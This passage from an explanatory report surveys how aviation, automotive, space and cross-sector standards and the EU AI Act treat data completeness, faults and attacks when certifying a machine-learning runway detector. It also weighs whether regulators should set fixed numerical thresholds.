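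Testing the finished model is the weakest protection against an adversary who supplies training images, because a tester would have to guess the trigger. Recording where each image came from, and checking that nobody has changed it since, reduces the number of people who could have planted a trigger.

The threat model itself may be incomplete, which is one reason Ashmore and colleagues' challenge DM06 remains difficult. Independent reviewers can look for missing attackers, and the team can repeat its tests when researchers publish a new method. The team also has to revise the threat model when the aircraft changes. If an airline adds a wireless port for downloading camera recordings, someone outside the aircraft may gain access to the data link, and A grows even though the machine learning model has not changed.

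## What do standards and regulators require?

A team that has tested the runway detector against all four kinds of input must still persuade a regulator that the tests are sufficient. As of October 2026, the texts it can use are mostly guidance, drafts and voluntary standards. They mainly cover O and tend to leave faults and attacks to be handled in the design of the whole system. None specifies a number for how complete a test set must be.

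### The European concept paper

The main European text for aviation is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper. It contains numbered objectives for the *applicant*, the company that seeks approval. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which is a kind of evidence that EASA expects to accept. Stefani and colleagues describe how four of the objectives deal with data:

- *DA-04*: the applicant writes down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including their completeness, representativeness and origin.
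- *DM-07*: the applicant verifies the data. One anticipated means, DM-07-2, treats data as representative if their distribution is the one prescribed for the input space. Another, DM-07-5, concerns the independence of the data sets from one another.
- *DM-08*: the applicant confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness.
- *LM-16*: the applicant shows that the verification of the trained model is complete. Here EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters.

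For the runway detector, the team would first record its targets, such as 2% night landings and coverage of all 1,124 valid pairs of conditions. It would then compare the share of night landings in the data with the 2% target, check that no runway appears in both the training and the test data, and count the pairs that the data covers. A test set with equal numbers of day and night landings would fail a literal reading of DM-07-2. A team that wants the extra night images would have to justify a different prescribed distribution or reweight the results.

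The concept paper sets no numerical thresholds. DM-07-2 names suitable statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, but doesn't specify how close the match must be. The applicant must propose and defend the level that is "necessary" under DM-08. The pairwise count also depends on which parameters and bins the applicant chooses.

Other objectives in the concept paper cover the remaining kinds of input. Applicants should give the system a way to monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions, and identify security risks that could affect safety. For faults and attacks, these objectives include no equivalent of the pairwise count.

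### From guidance to aviation rules

The concept paper is not law, but according to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency already applies the first concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*. These are requirements written for a product that the existing rules don't adequately cover.

EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

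The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at two levels of automation. At Level 1, the AI system assists a person. At Level 2, it cooperates with a person and may act under human oversight. A runway detector that shows the crew a position would be at Level 1. If an aircraft without a pilot used the detector to land, the system would be at Level 3, which the proposal does not cover. EASA (2026) explores Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

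For the conference, EASA also drew up questions that authorities can put to applicants. These include whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the operator will detect data drift and cyber threats. An authority could use these questions to ask about O, F and A, although they don't define a sufficient answer. EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system.

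### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft.

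The draft also excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft covers only level C and below. An unnoticed error in the runway detector could cause a crash, so its designers could use the standard only if independent checks lowered the detector's level in the safety assessment.

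Sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links count as *random hardware* in the draft. Engineers normally estimate how often such parts fail and design the system to tolerate the failures, which suits a cracked lens or a dead pixel. But a wrong unit in the frame's age is a design mistake present in every aircraft from the first flight, so engineers have to catch it by reviewing the interfaces and the conventional software instead.

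The first issue does not cover information security. In July 2025, the committee approved a security subgroup, which planned to consult outside bodies such as EASA and the FAA and to do a gap analysis of security concerns.

ED-324 is behind schedule. A EUROCAE working group page gave the end of 2025 as its target. The 2025 presentation gave a later date of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot still to resolve. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development.

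### The US position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no counterpart to EASA's detailed data objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that continue to learn. In it, the FAA favours introducing AI in small steps with the help of industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 matters in the United States too.

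*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems. This report, held in the US transport department's repository, covers research from 2021 to 2024 and doesn't set FAA policy.

Applicants must still meet the ordinary certification rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that engineers already evaluate equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data for conventional aircraft software. An American runway detector would therefore need evidence on F and on inputs outside O, even without a rule written for machine learning.

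### Road vehicles

Car engineers divide the problem among several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The three correspond roughly to F, A and O, respectively.

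ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the system until the risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving on public roads or running randomly chosen simulations, and add any they find to the known ones. They would have added the combination of a flooded lane and a faster road if they had found it in testing before it occurred during deployment in San Antonio.

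Nobody can list all unknown scenarios, so the standard doesn't require a complete list. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and derives a validation target from it. If the criterion were one hazardous event in a million kilometres, about three million kilometres of representative driving without such an event would support it with 95% confidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI. It defines a life cycle for data sets, in which engineers analyse how faults in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour, derive requirements and verify the data against them. The properties to consider include completeness and representativeness, but the developers decide what these terms mean for a given function.

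UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles, is based on a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) reports that safety cases have become a best practice for autonomous vehicles since the standard appeared in 2020. UL 4600 lists many topics the argument must address, including the operational design domain (ODD), departures from it, and faults. It requires a security plan but does not specify the plan's technical content. It also sets no minimum for road performance, so an independent assessor judges whether the argument is convincing.

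### Space

ECSS writes common standards for European space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidance but imposes no requirements, so each project still sets its own. The handbook applies to all software except category A, where a failure could have catastrophic consequences.

The handbook contains guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data. It also recommends a *safety cage*, which is separate software that runs alongside the model and keeps the system out of dangerous states. It lists failure modes for machine learning and gives an example of failure modes and effects analysis.

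Unusually, the handbook also contains a numerical rule of thumb for performance. It uses the *F1 score*, which combines the share of reported objects that are real (precision, P) with the share of real objects that the model finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Developers should aim for a score above 0.9 and discard models that score below 0.8. ECSS adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and how critical it is.

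### Guidance for any sector

AMLAS, published by the University of York in 2021, is a method for building the safety argument for a machine learning component. Calinescu and Paterson, who co-wrote the 2019 survey, also worked on AMLAS, which uses the survey's four headings for data requirements: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The developer writes requirements under each heading, justifies them and shows that the data meet them. At the later integration stage, the developer also has to consider erroneous inputs from the rest of the system.

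The Safety Critical Systems Club published its objectives in 2022 with less prescribed structure. Three of them concern the inputs directly:

- *COM1-4*: "Adverse effects arising from distribution shift are protected against."
- *COM2-4*: "Performance boundaries are established and complied with."
- *COM2-5*: "The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage."

COM1-4 starts from the data, while COM2-4 starts from the wider system and its use. A separate architecture objective, ARC1-2, covers inputs outside the boundaries and requires the system to tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training inputs. No objective is specific to attacks, but the guidance discusses poisoned data under data control, where it suggests checksums, and adversarial inputs under performance measurement.

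The club deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" so that the guidance fits many industries, and it expects users to justify their interpretation. It acknowledged in 2022 that the objectives rested more on theory than on practice. The next version, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same stated aim and scope and still relies on "appropriate" and "suitable". The club published comparisons with other guidance separately, in SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), which still refers to the 2022 objectives.

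Developers can turn to security standards for help with attacks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which sets 13 principles for systems based on deep neural networks, from design to end of life. The standard treats data poisoning as a risk specific to AI. The runway detector's team could use it to organise protection against a malicious supplier of images, but would still need its own threat model for a panel beside the runway.

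### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that is a law. Article 10 requires the data sets of high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must suit the intended purpose and, where the purpose requires it, the place and setting of use. A detector for Alpine airports would therefore need data that reflect mountains and snow. The Act doesn't define how to measure completeness.

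Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, within the system or in its environment, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Providers must also take suitable measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and other attacks on AI. Both requirements apply to the whole system, so a fallback to satellite positioning could count towards compliance, as could a more robust model.

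These articles don't apply directly to aircraft or cars. The Act amends the laws for those sectors so that the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the same part of the Act. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet the requirements of Articles 10 and 15 in the form that EASA gives them. For cars, the requirements come through the rules on vehicle approval.

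According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Guidance on the Act is also incomplete. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification* (2026) describes draft guidelines on which products count as high-risk, open for comment until 23 June. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity. In May, three were available as drafts and most were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

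### Should regulators set fixed thresholds?

Conventional aircraft software offers a precedent for fixed thresholds. Under the standard DO-178C, tests of level C software must run every statement, and tests of level A software must also achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Every applicant knows the target in advance, and assessors will rarely disagree about whether a program has reached it. Without such a target for data, an applicant may choose a threshold after seeing its results, and a cautious applicant may spend far more than a competitor on the same approval.

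The precedent works because a program has a definite number of statements, whereas the number of conditions in an ODD depends on how its parameters are divided into bins. A regulator who required 95% coverage of all pairs would also have to specify the parameters and bins. Those specified for a runway detector would be useless for a collision-avoidance system.

Fixed performance thresholds have a similar weakness. On the unbalanced set, where 950 of the 1,000 images show a runway, the useless component that always reports a runway has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is about 0.97, above ECSS's threshold of 0.9.

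A fixed pass mark for representativeness can also reject good data. Suppose the regulator required each of the detector's ten parameters to pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level. Even if the data came from the right distribution and the parameters were independent, the dataset would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. A 1% level would reduce this to about 10%, but would also let more real mismatches through. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins Aerospace found in their trial that changing the level could change the result and needed further justification.

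Regulators already set numerical limits on how often harmful failures may occur. For large aircraft, guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. If the detector is used once per flight hour, a team relying on testing alone would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to show that it meets the limit for major failures, and 30 million for hazardous ones. These numbers help explain why a cautious first standard would stop at level C, although the committee gives the novelty of the technology as its reason.

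There is a stronger case for setting the permitted harm centrally and deriving the data thresholds separately for each function. The applicant and regulator would agree on the bins, the combinations and the allowed failure rates before testing begins, and record them under DA-04. Agreeing on these in advance would keep applicants from changing them afterwards, but it requires assessors who can judge the derivation, and small authorities may not have them. A few minimums could still apply to everyone, such as at least one test for every valid pair in the agreed list.

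### How the texts divide the inputs

EASA comes closest to defining completeness, because it specifies both the domain to cover and the size of the combinations. AMLAS and the AI Act require completeness but let the developer decide how to measure it. Instead of completeness, ISO 21448 requires a limit on remaining risk, and UL 4600 requires an argument that an assessor has to accept.

Some faults can go untested because the work is split between teams. The hardware engineers calculate how often a lens cracks, and the machine learning engineers test the detector on images from the ODD. Both teams can follow their own standards without anyone testing the detector on images from a cracked lens. Attacks can be missed in the same way if the security team protects the data link and nobody considers objects placed beside the runway. A manufacturer can prevent these omissions by assigning every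 fault, and every attacker in the threat model, to a named team.

| Text and status | I: all accepted inputs | O: expected inputs | F: faults | A: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | Monitor whether inputs are within the ODD | Prescribed distribution; pairs of ODD values | Safety assessment; robustness in adverse conditions | Assess security risks that affect safety |
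| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft, as presented in 2025) | No separate item | Data quality requirements from the system level | Sensors and data links treated as random hardware | Out of scope |
| FAA (roadmap and ordinary certification rules) | Invalid inputs, as for other software | No detailed data objectives | Equipment failures and degraded sensor data | No detailed objectives for attacks on models |
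| ISO 21448 (standard) | No separate item | Known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Left to ISO 26262 | Left to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (specification) | No separate item | Data requirements derived from a safety analysis | Extends ISO 26262 to AI | Left mainly to security standards |
| UL 4600 (standard) | Argument must cover departures from the ODD | Argument must cover the ODD | Argument must cover faults | Security plan |
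| ECSS handbook (guidance) | Safety cage around the model | Guidelines for selecting and validating data | Failure modes and effects analysis | Refers to EU cybersecurity guidance |
| AMLAS (guidance) | No separate item | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Erroneous inputs considered at integration | No separate stage |
| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives, 2022 (guidance) | Boundaries (COM2-4) and tolerance (ARC1-2) | Distribution shift (COM1-4); "appropriate" coverage (COM2-5) | Handled mainly in the architecture | Discussed under other objectives |
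| AI Act (law; reaches aircraft and cars through sector rules) | No separate item | Representative data, complete as far as possible (Article 10) | Resilience, for example through backups (Article 15) | Measures against poisoning and adversarial examples (Article 15) |
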